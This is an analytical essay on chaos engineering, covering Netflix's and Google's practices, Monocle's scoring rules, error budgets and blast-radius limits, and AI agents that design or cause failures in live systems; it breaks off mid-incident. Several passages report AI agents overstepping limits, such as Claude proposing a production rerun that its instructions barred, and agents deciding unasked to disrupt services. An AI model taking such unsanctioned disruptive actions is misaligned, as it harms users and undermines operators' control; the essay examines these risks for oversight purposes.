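# Rules for Automated Systems and AI Agents That Deliberately Cause Failures in Live Environments

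## What it means to cause failures on purpose in a live system

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately causing failures in a working computer system to learn whether the system can withstand them. Engineers often do this in production, the live environment that real users or physical processes depend on, rather than in a test copy. Their basic technique is fault injection, which means making a component fail, slow down or return errors. An engineer might switch off one server out of several hundred and see whether customers notice. Internet companies developed the practice from the mid-2000s on. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviews 96 sources on the practice and describes its use at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Slack, among others, and in finance and healthcare.

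Engineers who cause failures on purpose have norms for doing so: they limit the harm an experiment can do, get approval, watch for damage, and make sure they can stop the experiment and restore the system. These norms took shape when a person chose each failure or wrote the program that caused it. AI agents can now design such experiments. These are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions through tools with little step-by-step direction. An agent with access to a live system could also decide, without being asked, that breaking something would do good. How well the existing norms apply to an agent depends on how much of the decision it makes.

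### Why break a system that works

Engineers also look for weaknesses in test copies, where failures don't affect customers, but a copy differs from the live system in important ways. A 2017 O'Reilly book by Netflix engineers describes the differences. The live system holds real data and settings. Its users send requests that no test author thought of, and engineers and scripts change it throughout the day. It also relies on other companies' services, whose behaviour nobody can fully reproduce. On Christmas Eve 2012, for example, trouble in an Amazon service that spreads traffic across servers caused a significant outage at Netflix.

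Some failures also arise only from the interaction of parts that each work as designed, so testing each part alone would not reveal them. The same book gives a hypothetical example based on real events. A phone loses its connection and stores up several hundred requests for one customer's page. When the connection returns, the requests all go to one server, because the system assigns each customer to a single server. The server cannot fetch that much from the database, so it answers from a saved copy, which takes far less work. Its processor load drops, so an automatic rule for removing idle servers removes it. Other servers take over its customers, some of whom get a less personalised page and reload it. The reloads push more servers onto saved copies, and the rule removes those servers too, until the whole service stalls.

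A dependency is a component that another component needs to work, and a fallback is the simpler response a system gives when a dependency fails. Fallbacks run rarely, so nobody knows whether they still work. Netflix (2011) compared them to a spare tyre, because a driver who has never changed one does not know whether it holds air. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), the paper that set out Netflix's approach, cites a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to the mishandling of non-fatal errors.

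Google's experience suggests that the problem extends to people and paperwork. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes the company's annual Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in which staff simulated an earthquake near headquarters by taking down a data centre. Some teams tried to save their services by moving them to their office workstations, but the organisers had cut off the offices as well. The outage also broke the login systems and locked most teams out of their machines. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the line held only 40 callers.

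DiRT has caused accidental outages and some lost revenue, and the Netflix engineers admit in the O'Reilly book that some of their experiments affected more users than planned. Their defence is that a small harm now is better than a large outage later. This seems right where the failure would have happened anyway and somebody repairs what the experiment uncovers. Still, the people making this judgement run the programmes themselves. Their accounts show convincingly that deliberate failures expose hidden faults, but they do not compare the harm prevented with the harm done.

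### From Google's drills to written principles

Google's site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running, founded DiRT in 2006. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, they had noticed that a staged emergency is much easier to analyse than a real one. They began with role-playing exercises. Krishnan reports that the early tests had to be safe and cause no disruption, and that some were not very useful. Later exercises brought down offices and groups of machines in data centres without notice.

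After moving its service onto rented cloud servers, any of which could disappear at any time, Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switched off live servers at random. Owotogbe and colleagues date Netflix's first work of this kind to 2008; the company described the program publicly in July 2011. Chaos Monkey ran during business hours with engineers standing by, so that recovery would already be automatic when a server failed at three on a Sunday morning. The program also changed how Netflix built its services. Basiri and colleagues reported in their 2017 paper that all Netflix engineers routinely designed services to survive the loss of a server. Netflix later ran larger exercises, including one that simulated the loss of an entire Amazon region by redirecting its traffic elsewhere.

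The 2017 paper, which first appeared in a magazine in 2016, defined the practice and gave it four principles: state a hypothesis about normal behaviour, vary real-world events, experiment in production, and automate the experiments to run continuously. The online *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in March 2019, includes a fifth principle, to minimise the blast radius. The blast radius is the people, systems and data that an action could harm, including those beyond its intended target. Netflix had already confined some experiments to a subset of users, but the later text explicitly obliges engineers to contain the harm.

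### One experiment from start to finish

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) shows how an experiment runs through the example of Netflix's bookmarks service, which stores the point where each viewer paused.

An experiment begins with the steady state, the measurable normal behaviour that it should not disturb. Netflix counts how many viewers start a video each second. The count varies with the time of day, so engineers compare it with the count at the same time a week earlier rather than with a fixed limit. They prefer it to measures like processor load because it reflects the service viewers get, while a busy server may not affect them.

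Next the engineer states a hypothesis. If the bookmarks service fails, viewers should still be able to start videos, because the fallback is to play from the beginning. The engineer should expect the hypothesis to hold. If the team already expects the system to break, the O'Reilly book recommends fixing the weakness first, because the experiment would hurt customers and teach the team nothing.

The software now picks 1% of active users at random as the experimental group and another 1% as a control group. In the example, the service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers. The software builds two copies of it, with two servers each, and sends one group of users to each copy. It then labels every request from the experimental group so that any call to bookmarks returns an error. Bookmarks itself keeps running, and everyone outside the experimental group can still reach it.

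If the hypothesis holds, the two groups start videos at about the same rate, apart from chance differences. This comparison can miss a fault that affects only one rare brand of television, because the overall rate would barely change even if none of that brand's owners could watch anything.

During the run, the software checks a stop condition, a limit set in advance that ends the experiment when a measurement crosses it. Netflix's ordinary measurements were typically about five minutes old, too old to protect the viewers involved, so the engineers added a feed that counts successful and failed video starts every second. To end the experiment, the software only has to stop labelling requests and delete the miniature copies. Reversing a change in this way, so that the system returns to its earlier state, is called a rollback. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a fault injection service that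 lets customers define conditions for stopping and rolling back.

Rollback is easy here because the fault was only a label on a request. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effects, as when someone deletes the only copy of some data. Adedeji observes in *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems* that payment systems violate three assumptions of standard practice: that experiments stop cleanly, that engineers can know the blast radius in advance, and that they may experiment in production. In one deployment, automatic retries multiplied the load on a database by 2.4.

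The last step is to repair the weakness an experiment exposes. In another experiment, Netflix engineers added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. The calling program had a fixed pool of threads, each able to handle one call at a time, and soon all of them were waiting. Ten threads, each held for 0.9 seconds, can complete only about eleven calls a second. Further calls went straight to the fallback, so the team shortened the time the program would wait before giving up. Passing an experiment shows only that the system can handle the fault the engineers injected. Netflix once confirmed that its system could cope when a certain service returned errors, but later had an incident in which that service's servers were missing from the company's internal directory altogether, a failure the experiment had not imitated.

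### Accident, sabotage and security testing

A server can fail by accident, in an experiment or through sabotage. When a disk wears out, nobody has chosen the moment or is standing by to respond. An angry employee who pulls the plug commits sabotage, even if the outage exposes a weakness that the company is later glad to have fixed. Security testers, like chaos engineers, have the owner's permission, but they act as attackers and look for a way in. A chaos experiment tests whether the service survives ordinary failures, and the result is useful either way.

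Some of Netflix's early programs do not fit these categories neatly. Besides Chaos Monkey, Netflix in 2011 described a program that shut down servers for not following good practice and another that shut down servers with security flaws. Neither tested a hypothesis. Each shut down servers because a rule classed doing so as beneficial, although people had written the rule and Netflix owned the servers.

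### Who, or what, decides

In the simplest arrangement, a program runs an experiment that people have approved. Chaos Monkey and the bookmarks experiment both work this way. People need not approve each run separately. Netflix later let software generate experiments from a scoring formula, in effect under a standing approval. A standing approval is permission that people give in advance for a class of actions rather than a single action. Ready-made experiments are now on sale. AWS (2026) announced in August that its Resilience Hub would offer pre-configured tests based on a service's architecture, for events such as the loss of a region.

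An AI agent can also design the experiments itself, within a mandate. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a research system built at the Japanese telecoms company NTT. It uses language models to define the steady state, invent a failure scenario, plan the experiment, diagnose the result and rewrite the system's configuration until the checks pass. In a test on a demonstration web shop, the researchers left one component without a spare copy. ChaosEater corrected this in four of five runs, and each run took about 25 minutes and cost about $0.84. The underlying model dated from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of the limits of current agents. For security reasons, the researchers allow ChaosEater to run only in development environments, and they want a way to control how far its faults spread and a separate monitor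 to oversee it.

In *Ask Your AI Agent to Break Your Cloud App*, Mishra (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code inject faults, repair a data pipeline and replay the same faults, all on an emulated cloud. A design AWS published in June 2026 has agents map a system's dependencies and write experiments that may run in production, but AWS recommends that people approve each experiment template before it runs there.

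In the remaining case, nobody has asked for an experiment, and the agent itself decides that a disruption is worthwhile. It might cut off one service to save the others, or take down a machine it considers dangerous. Such decisions can arise from routine maintenance. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to make agents the first responders to outages, who would call in humans only when stuck. Hochstein, who co-wrote both Netflix papers, treats this as a form of control automation, because operations work consists of taking actions to keep a system healthy, and considers AI agents perhaps the most complex software ever built. An agent in that position needs the power to restart and disconnect things, which also enables it to cause disruptions.

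### Where the human assumptions weaken

Human practice assumes that the intent behind a failure is known. An approved experiment has a hypothesis before anyone causes the fault, so a colleague who sees errors can find out whether someone planned them. ChaosEater preserves part of this, because its models write their checks as code that a person can read. But the same system chooses what counts as normal, sets the threshold and writes the check, and a poor choice can pass through all three steps without anyone objecting. When an agent acts on its own judgement, colleagues may see only an outage. An explanation given afterwards is a weak substitute for a hypothesis, because it can be adjusted to fit the result.

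Knowledge of the system weakens less steadily. People never had complete knowledge, and the O'Reilly book doubts that any architect can hold a large system in mind. AWS reports that its agents map dependencies in two to four hours, where people need weeks. That is a vendor's figure, but an agent that reads live settings will plausibly know some things the staff have forgotten. It will also miss anything nobody recorded. In Google's earthquake drill, an approval-tracking system switched over successfully but was useless because all the critical approvers were in the office that the drill had cut off. Netflix also found that automatically generated experiments had to use a narrower range of faults than someone who knew the service could have tried. When an agent decides alone, nobody with that knowledge checks its plan.

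Having "engineers standing by" protects customers only if events move slowly enough for the engineers to act. People can schedule an approved program around office hours. The AWS design allows for 15 to 20 experiments in 15 to 45 minutes before a major release, which leaves little time to think about each one. At Netflix, checking whether a single automated finding was genuine was slow and tedious. An agent that chooses when to act may do so several times before the first effects show up in measurements that lag by five minutes.

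Finally, someone is supposed to be responsible. The *Principles of Chaos Engineering* make the engineer responsible for containing harm, and in the approved case that engineer chose the experiment or wrote the rule that chose it. Under a mandate, the responsibility passes to whoever set the limits or signed off on the plan. But NTT's researchers and AWS both promote their systems as a way for teams without specialists to do chaos engineering, and a reviewer who could not have designed an experiment is less able to recognize that it is dangerous. When an agent decides alone, the operator can be held responsible for giving it access, but nobody accepted the risk beforehand or weighed that particular disruption against its benefits.

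## How an automated system chooses which failure to cause

The team that built Netflix's experiment platform first asked the engineers behind each service to design their own experiments. Few did so regularly, even after the team had advised several groups directly, because an experiment on live traffic is complicated even when the form that starts it is simple. The team then wrote Monocle, a program that gathers information about Netflix's services, uses it to generate experiments, and runs them in production. Basiri and colleagues published Monocle's scoring rules in 2019, in the paper that also describes the bookmarks experiment. The rules are short enough to work through by hand, and they give a baseline for judging later systems in which a language model chooses the experiments.

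### How Monocle ranks experiments

Monocle deals with two kinds of dependency, clients and commands. A client is the code one service uses to call another over the network. A command is a wrapper that engineers put around an operation that might fail, usually one of those calls. The wrapper limits how long the operation may take and can supply a fallback.

For each dependency, Monocle can generate three experiments: make the call fail outright, delay it until it nearly reaches its time limit, or delay it past the limit. It first estimates how much the system relies on the dependency:

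criticality = dependency priority × traffic score × (1 + retries) × number of interactions

Commands have a dependency priority of 100 and clients have a priority of 1, because the team wanted to check the fallbacks first. The traffic score depends on the largest share of incoming requests that used the dependency in the past seven days. The score is 0 if that share is below 0.1%, 10 if it is below 1%, 100 if it is below 10%, and 1,000 otherwise. Retries are the extra attempts a program makes when a call fails. The number of interactions is the number of clients inside a command, or the number of commands around a client.

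Monocle then scores each possible experiment:

priority = criticality × safety × experiment weight

Safety is either +1 or −1. The weight is 3 for an outright failure, 2 for a delay just short of the limit and 1 for a delay past it.

Suppose a command wraps one client, 40% of incoming requests use it, and the program retries once. Its criticality is 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. If the command has a working fallback, the experiment that makes the command fail scores 200,000 × 1 × 3 = 600,000, so it runs before the two delay experiments, which score 400,000 and 200,000. If the fallback is missing, safety becomes −1 and the formula gives −600,000. The real program reverses the weights of negative scores to keep them in order, but the score is still negative. Monocle runs only experiments with positive scores, so it will not run this one until someone adds a fallback.

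The scores have no unit. An experiment that scores 600,000 runs before one that scores 400,000, but the scores don't measure how many viewers an experiment might help or hurt. A dependency that fewer than one request in a thousand uses gets a traffic score of 0, and multiplying by that score makes its priority 0. Monocle therefore never tests it, however much those few users need it.

### When Monocle refuses

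Monocle sets safety to −1 in any of these situations:

- Someone has put the dependency on a list of things that Monocle must not test.
- Monocle's data about the dependency is out of date.
- The dependency has a critical weakness, such as a client with no command around it.
- A user has recorded that its failure affects video starts, downloads, logins or sign-ups.
- The experiment would make the call fail, and there is no fallback.
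- The experiment would delay the call, and the dependency both lacks a fallback and has a time limit that needs adjusting.

Even when an experiment has a positive score, Monocle skips it if it is already running, if it ran within a set number of days, or if it failed earlier and no person has looked at the result. The last check prevents the program from repeating a harmful experiment before anyone has read the first finding.

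Monocle multiplies by −1 when an experiment is unsafe, so no amount of criticality can make that experiment acceptable. If it instead subtracted estimated harm from estimated benefit, a sufficiently important dependency could outweigh a missing fallback. Stale data is also enough to bar an experiment. These rules keep Monocle from experimenting on the most fragile parts of the system, but this seems acceptable because the engineers already know about those weaknesses and can repair them without a demonstration.

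The veto's reliability depends on the evidence behind it. Monocle treats a dependency as safe to fail if it has a fallback and past measurements show the fallback succeeding. But a fallback that has handled a few errors may still fail when every call to the dependency fails at once.

### What automation cost Netflix

Monocle found time limits that engineers had set wrongly, and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. But it tried a narrower range of faults than an expert could have, because it had to use general rules to identify each one as harmless to customers. Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, calls experimental design a skill and describes how software generated some experiments while engineers could still define others.

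People checked every finding because service teams would have stopped trusting the results after a few false alarms. False alarms were easy to trigger because errors are so rare that one faulty television retrying over and over can make its whole group look unhealthy. The team had to tune the length of each experiment, the amount of traffic and the thresholds for stopping early. Hochstein adds that safety features make the system more complex, and shows an error log from a crash in the fault injection code itself. Netflix's applications shared the library containing that code, so a bug in it could have spread much further than any planned experiment.

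Some of Monocle's benefit came without running any experiments. To generate experiments, it had to collect settings that Netflix had never displayed together. One warning was about a command that timed out after 1,000 milliseconds on a call that could take up to 4,000. Engineers found several such mismatches just by reading the screen. Experiments on real users should be credited only with finding problems that simpler methods like this would have missed.

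### ChaosEater hands the choice to a language model

ChaosEater, the research system from NTT, uses a language model that works through a fixed series of roles instead of Monocle's scoring. It works with Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines and that engineers control through configuration files. ChaosEater first deploys the system those files describe. The model then summarises each file, lists possible weaknesses and guesses what the application is for.

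Next it picks a measure of the steady state, such as the number of running copies of a component, and writes a pass-or-fail test with a threshold that the current value meets. It also proposes a scenario in which the system might fail, such as a cyberattack or a Black Friday rush, and simulates it with faults available in Chaos Mesh, an existing tool. It sets the scope, type and strength of each fault in a separate step.

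The experiment runs the tests on the healthy system, injects the faults, and runs the tests again to see whether the system has recovered. Some tests can also run during the faults. Ordinary code checks whether the tests passed. If any failed, the model attempts a repair and repeats the experiment, up to three times in the published trials.

Kikuta and colleagues tested ChaosEater on two systems, each with a weakness they had planted or deliberately left in. The smaller was a web server described by two files, with a setting that stopped it from restarting after a crash. ChaosEater corrected the setting in all five runs, at about 11 minutes and $0.21 a run. The larger was the demonstration shop, with 29 files, where forming the hypothesis accounted for about half the cost of a run. ChaosEater left the weakness in place in only one shop run, where it completed a cycle that called for no repair.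 The researchers rightly count this cycle as valid, but it shows that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of hypothesis.

Two outside engineers and three language models then rated one run on each system, and all of them gave every phase at least 3 out of 5. These ratings are modest evidence because one of the raters was GPT-4o, the model that had done the work, and nobody rated the other eight runs. The reviewers also asked for more complicated failures, such as a fault that reaches several components indirectly.

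No published test has run ChaosEater in production. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025), in *Fully Automating Chaos Engineering with Large Language Models*, report that it fails to find hidden flaws in systems that are already fairly resilient, and put its ability at or below that of human engineers. They also say that before production use, it would need a way to stop attackers from using it as a proxy against live services. Its workflow filters harmful instructions from users but has no step comparable to Monocle's safety score, and for now its safety depends on being run outside production.

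### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent deployment, the language model operates the app being tested, and people decide which services may fail. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz et al., 2026) describes a system at the ride-hailing company Uber that had run more than 180,000 tests since early 2024. The model, GPT-4o, reads the screen, selects what to tap and tries to book a ride or order a meal while some of the services behind the app are failing. Uber's teams grade every service by importance, and the tests inject faults only into those graded as non-critical, where a failure should not stop a customer from getting a ride.

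Uber needed a model because testing 61 tasks in 50 cities under 7 kinds of failure would take 21,350 separate scripts, and each could break whenever a designer moved a button. The model still works when screens change, and a matching run without faults shows whether a failure has some other cause. Uber limits the faults to requests from test accounts to avoid stranding a real passenger. This means it cannot use the system to test lost network traffic or the failure of an outside payment company. The tests uncovered 23 weaknesses, 12 of them severe enough to block trips or orders. In one case, a failure in a service of the lowest grade took down an important payments feature.

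Other tools do automate the choice of fault. Red Hat (2025) introduced Krkn-AI, which scans a Kubernetes system for components and uses an evolutionary algorithm to discover experiments. The algorithm tries many candidates, keeps those that score best and varies them to produce the next round. Imoto explains in *I Let Claude Design 4 Chaos Experiments via MCP* that the search favours faults that push a service only just past its performance targets, because people tend to overlook those. This aim is sensible on a test copy, but in production it would need a separate limit, because the algorithm gives an experiment a higher score for breaching a target.

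Steadybit, which sells chaos engineering software, lets language models consult a customer's past experiments and incident reports, so the models can work from failures that really happened. Some research with similar names is about testing the agents themselves. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists several tools that inject faults into AI agents to see how the agents cope.

### The error budget: whether to experiment now

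Monocle's rules concern the dependency and the experiment. Apart from the minimum gap between runs, they don't depend on how the service has performed recently. Many companies assess recent performance against an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept over a period. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* defines it as one minus the availability target. With a 99.9% target, the budget for a 30-day month is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Companies can also count requests. In Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), a service with the same target that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

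Under Thurgood's policy for software releases, a team whose service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks stops all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes. The same reasoning applies to a chaos experiment, a risk the team can usually postpone.

The calculation depends greatly on whether the experiment stays within its limits. Suppose an experiment makes every request from 1% of users fail for half an hour. If traffic is even, this uses about as much of the monthly budget as a total outage of 0.3 minutes, which is less than 1%. If the fault spreads and stops the whole service for ten minutes, it uses about 23%. Under Thurgood's policy, any incident that uses more than 20% requires a formal review. Now suppose an earlier outage has already used 38 minutes. The remaining 5.2 minutes would easily cover the planned experiment, but not a ten-minute outage. A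 check before an experiment should therefore compare the remaining budget with a plausible bad outcome as well as the intended one.

Google has also treated unused error budget as a reason to cause a failure. Its internal Chubby service, which other programs use to coordinate, was so reliable that teams built services that could not run without it. Google responded with planned outages, described in its *Service Level Objectives*, to keep teams from expecting more reliability than it had promised. This works because Google runs both Chubby and the services that depend on it. An agent that followed the same rule without knowing which services depend on its target could cause an outage after every reliable month.

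According to O'Reilly's account, a team can spend its budget "on anything we want", so the budget cannot show whether an experiment is worth doing. The budget also doesn't cover every kind of harm. Google measures durability, the likelihood that a system keeps its data, separately from availability. If an agent deleted the only copy of a customer's files while the service kept answering requests, the availability budget would hardly change.

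Agents that repair systems may never check the budget. Sayali Patil, an infrastructure engineer, argued in a 2026 guest article for VentureBeat that people usually look at the dashboards before starting a chaos experiment, while an agent restarts a slow service without looking. In Patil's example, the agent restarts the service during peak traffic, while a shared pool of database connections is 87% full and the database is rebuilding an index. The waiting requests all reach the recovering service at once, and the slowdown becomes a wider failure.

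Patil proposes a shared "resilience budget" that experiments and agents would both draw on. It would combine how fast errors are using up the allowance, the trend in response times, the load on shared components and signs that users are having trouble. Patil bases the proposal on interviews with practitioners and reports no trial of it. Sharing the budget still seems right, because two actions that each fit within it may exceed it together.

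### Comparing expected benefit with expected harm

A permitted experiment can still do more harm than good. Its expected benefit is the chance that it reveals a weakness, times the chance that someone then repairs the weakness, times the chance that the weakness would otherwise have caused an outage, times the harm from that outage. Its expected harm is the harm from the planned disruption, plus the chance that the disruption spreads times the harm if it does. Neither Monocle nor ChaosEater calculates both the expected benefit and the expected harm. Monocle ranks the experiments it doesn't rule out, and ChaosEater's model picks a scenario that seems likely for the system.

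A high criticality score in Monocle raises both the potential benefit of an experiment and its potential harm. Netflix tests critical dependencies first because their faults would do the most damage, but an experiment on them can also do the most damage if it goes wrong. A dependency's importance is therefore a poor reason to go ahead. An experiment is more worthwhile when it is likely to teach something new or when the team can contain it more tightly.

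Uber's figures give a rough idea of how often a run finds a weakness. In 180,000 runs, Marcano and colleagues found one weakness for about every 7,800 runs, and a severe one for about every 15,000. A low rate is reasonable for this programme because it repeats its tests every night to catch new problems. But if the tests had used real customers, and each run had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the programme would have caused about 18 outages while finding 12 severe weaknesses. A person who runs four experiments a year can accept a risk per run that would be far too high for a system that runs this many.

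Whether and how quickly teams repair weaknesses also matters. Uber's teams had fixed 17 of the 23 weaknesses, with a median repair time of 64 days, because the weaknesses weren't hurting customers yet and other work came first. An automated system that finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them adds risk with each run but little benefit. Monocle guards against this crudely by refusing to repeat a failed experiment that nobody has examined.

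### When a model's judgement replaces fixed rules

*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by a language model with rule-based ones in OpenStack, an open-source system for running cloud services. The model used the surrounding code to create faults that would otherwise have required someone to write a special rule. But it could also change several behaviours at once or replace too much of the original program. A change that stops a service from starting tests something different from a small defect that lets bad data spread. The paper recommends explicitly controlling the size of each change and the purpose of the whole campaign.

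Imoto's blog post gives another example, though it is one person's unconfirmed account. Imoto asked Claude to design tests to run on a test copy of a payment service. Three experiments cut the number of available database connections by 30%, 50% and 70%, and the service kept working each time. The fourth cut them by 90% on three copies of the service at once and left retries unlimited. The error rate rose from 0.5% to 23% within 90 seconds, and the service was stuck before the automatic stop took effect. The calling program had retried so often that it hit its own rate limit, treated the rejections as further failures, and retried again. Imoto then found 11 brief episodes of the same pattern in six months of production logs.

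According to Imoto, nobody on the team would have proposed the fourth experiment, because it looked reckless. It was valuable because it went beyond what careful people would try, but for the same reason it would have caused a payment outage in production. Imoto's written instructions also encourage riskier experiments. After three successes in a row, Claude is to propose a wider blast radius or a new type of fault before stopping.

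The same instructions prohibited experiments in production, yet Claude once suggested repeating an experiment there to confirm the result. In terms of usefulness, the suggestion makes sense, because a result from production is more convincing. A short script blocked it because the script searches each request for production labels and does not weigh usefulness. This check works only if the labels are accurate. Uber's tests found a service in a test environment communicating with a production service in a way that could have affected payments, and a search for the word "production" would not have caught that.

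The two approaches differ most in how they handle missing or outdated information. When Monocle's data is stale, the experiment does not run. A model with an outdated map of the system can still produce a fluent plan, and Patil warns that it will not detect the error. Patil wants people to decide whenever the signals are ambiguous, because no monitoring system records everything that matters, such as how many staff are on duty over a holiday weekend or what a salesperson has promised a customer. Patil calls this limit structural rather than temporary. That is probably too strong, since a company could give an agent its staff rota and release calendar. But someone has to think of doing so, and even a better model will lack facts that nobody recorded.

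The evidence favours letting a model propose experiments that fixed rules can refuse. Uber's system, which has by far the longest record, is similar in that grades assigned by people decide what may fail. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a comparable system for repairs, called GuardedAct. It tries an AI-generated repair in a sandbox, predicts how far the effects would reach and checks how certain it is that they can be undone. Removing these safeguards one at a time showed that each contributed to safety.

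Monocle's rules are hardest to apply to an agent that decides for itself to disrupt something. They work because every action Monocle takes is an experiment with a named dependency and a score. An agent that restarts a server to fix a slowdown does not label the restart as an experiment, so a rule that covers only experiments would not apply. The rule has to cover the restart itself, whatever reason the agent gives for it.

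## Limiting how many people and systems an experiment can harm

Any method of choosing faults will sometimes lead to a bad choice, so chaos engineers also limit the damage one can do, usually by exposing only a small share of users or machines to the fault. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the practice, finds that experiments in production are generally preferable if engineers can control the fault injection. Netflix has described its limits in detail, and Google has described two occasions when a small action spread much further than anyone intended.

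### Netflix's limits

Netflix's early experiments had fewer safeguards. Hochstein recalls that one program that slowed live services was too dangerous to use. He also recalls a later tool that could make calls fail for, say, 10% of customer traffic. In *Testing in Production the Netflix Way*, Jones describes engineers crossing their fingers and watching the graphs together in a war room. The team then built the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), which enforces fixed limits.

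When ChAP runs the bookmarks experiment, the separate copies of the calling service protect everyone outside the two 1% groups. If the fault ties up every thread on the two experimental servers, the threads on the 180 ordinary servers remain available. The protection is incomplete because the copies share databases and other services with the rest of Netflix. If the fault makes the experimental servers send many extra requests, those requests reach the shared systems.

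Basiri and colleagues report that Netflix also caps the combined effect of all experiments running at one time at 5% of the traffic in any of its three geographical regions. Without this cap, ten teams could each run a 1% experiment and together expose 10% of users. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are likely to be at work.

ChAP also doesn't run experiments during a failover, when engineers move traffic out of a troubled region and into the other two. If the three regions normally carry equal traffic, each remaining region then carries 50% more than usual. ChAP sizes its miniature copies for normal traffic, so they could fail from the extra load alone. A mistake would also harm customers more, because Netflix has already lost the use of one region.

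An experiment needs a group large enough to show whether a weakness exists, but making the group larger than that causes needless harm. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an engineer diverts 0.3% of traffic for 30 minutes, half to the control group and half to the group with the fault.

Netflix still uses the platform this way. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes tests in which engineers deliberately corrupted the company's catalogue data, for example by blocking well-known titles, to see whether a new automatic check would catch the corruption before it reached all viewers. The tests used about 0.2% of global traffic and ran during business hours with staff on standby. The check caught the problems within 2.5 to 4 minutes, and the group with bad data had ten times as many errors as the control group. Such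 a small group was enough because missing popular titles quickly cause many errors, but a subtler fault would need more viewers or more time.

Some failures appear only at scale, so running a small experiment for longer won't reveal them. The 2017 platform paper gives a hypothetical case in which one service becomes overloaded and a second service, which depends on it, starts returning errors. A third service responds to those errors by calling the overloaded service directly, which makes the overload worse. An experiment on 0.15% of requests could reveal these direct calls, but it would add too little load to show the collapse that follows. A small experiment is therefore safer, but passing it is weaker evidence that the system would survive a full outage.

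### Harm that the averages hide

Netflix keeps each user in the same group for the whole experiment, usually 45 minutes to an hour. Tucker, in *A Sticky Situation*, compares this with the usual way of trying out new software, in which the system assigns each request separately. If a request fails on the changed servers under that method, the retry will probably succeed because it goes to an ordinary server. When users stay in one group, their retries fail too, which makes errors easier to see but puts those users at greater risk. Exposing 1% of traffic can therefore cause many people a brief error if requests are assigned separately, or leave fewer people without a service at all if users stay in one group.

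ChAP can usually end a harmful experiment within two or three minutes, but only if the harm shows up in its measurements. Suppose each group starts 100,000 videos during an experiment, and one viewer in a thousand owns the rare brand of television. If the fault stops that brand from playing anything, the experimental group loses about 100 starts. But assuming that viewers act independently, the two groups would typically differ by about 450 starts by chance even without a fault, so the experiment would pass.

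Netflix has considered several remedies, each with a drawback. It could include more owners of rare devices, but this would expose a larger share of them to the fault, which Basiri and colleagues were reluctant to do. It could count errors instead of successes, since errors are rare enough for a small group to affect the total. But error counts are so noisy that the team had to raise the stopping threshold substantially, which makes the automatic stop less sensitive. According to Jones, ChAP can also restrict an experiment to one type of device. A total failure would then be obvious, but all of the harm would fall on the owners of that device.

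Random selection at least limits the harm within each group, because an experiment on 1% of users reaches only about 1% of the owners of any device brand. An AI agent that picks targets by convenience might instead choose one server that handles every customer in a small town, exposing all of them while staying under an overall cap of 1%. A cap for agents should therefore apply within each region, device type and major customer as well as to the total.

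Netflix avoids experiments when it cannot measure their harm well. Tucker advises against these experiments on services with little traffic, because the software might not be able to determine whether to stop. In 2021 Netflix also did not run them on its sign-up pages, which it did not yet monitor well enough. The same rule would suit an agent authorized to design experiments, which should not expose even a few people if it cannot measure the harm to them.

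### When one database in a hundred was too many

Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that engineers had thoroughly reviewed and considered well contained. They wanted to find hidden dependencies on a test database, one of a hundred that made up a larger system. They planned to block all access to that database and see which services had trouble.

Within minutes, reports came from many services that people inside and outside Google could not reach key systems. Some systems worked only intermittently or in part. The engineers correctly assumed that the test was the cause and stopped it at once. They then tried to roll back the permission change but failed.

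They used another method, which they had already tested, to restore access to the database's replicas and standby copies. Meanwhile, they asked developers to fix a flaw in the software library that applications used to reach the database. Some teams reconfigured their own services to avoid the test database. Full access returned within an hour. Google concluded that the rollback procedure was flawed because nobody had tried it in a test environment, and that the flaw had lengthened the outage. It now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before tests on this scale.

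The limit failed because it capped the number of databases blocked rather than the number of users harmed. Blocking 1% of the databases would affect 1% of requests only if each request needed one database and the requests were evenly spread. If each request needed ten different databases out of the hundred, chosen at random, about 10% of requests would need the blocked one. If a flaw in a shared library made a program fail whenever any database was missing, every request through that program could fail. Netflix avoids part of this problem by labelling the requests of chosen users, so that its limit applies directly to the number of people.

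The engineers could not have known in advance how many people and systems the test would affect, because its purpose was to find hidden dependencies. They could have blocked 1% of requests to that database, then 10%, and checked for problems each time. This would have revealed many of the same dependencies while most users could still get through. An agent that proposes an experiment should have to state its limit as a number of people affected, and start with a smaller step when it cannot justify how it arrived at that number.

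### An empty filter that selected every machine

Google's other incident began with routine testing of the software that retires old equipment. Someone submitted two requests in a row to shut down the same small server installation, and the first attempt failed. On the second, the software looked up the machines in the rack, got an empty result, and passed it to the machine database as an empty filter. The database treated a filter with no conditions as a match for every machine. It then sent all the machines in installations of this kind worldwide to the Diskerase queue, which wipes hard drives.

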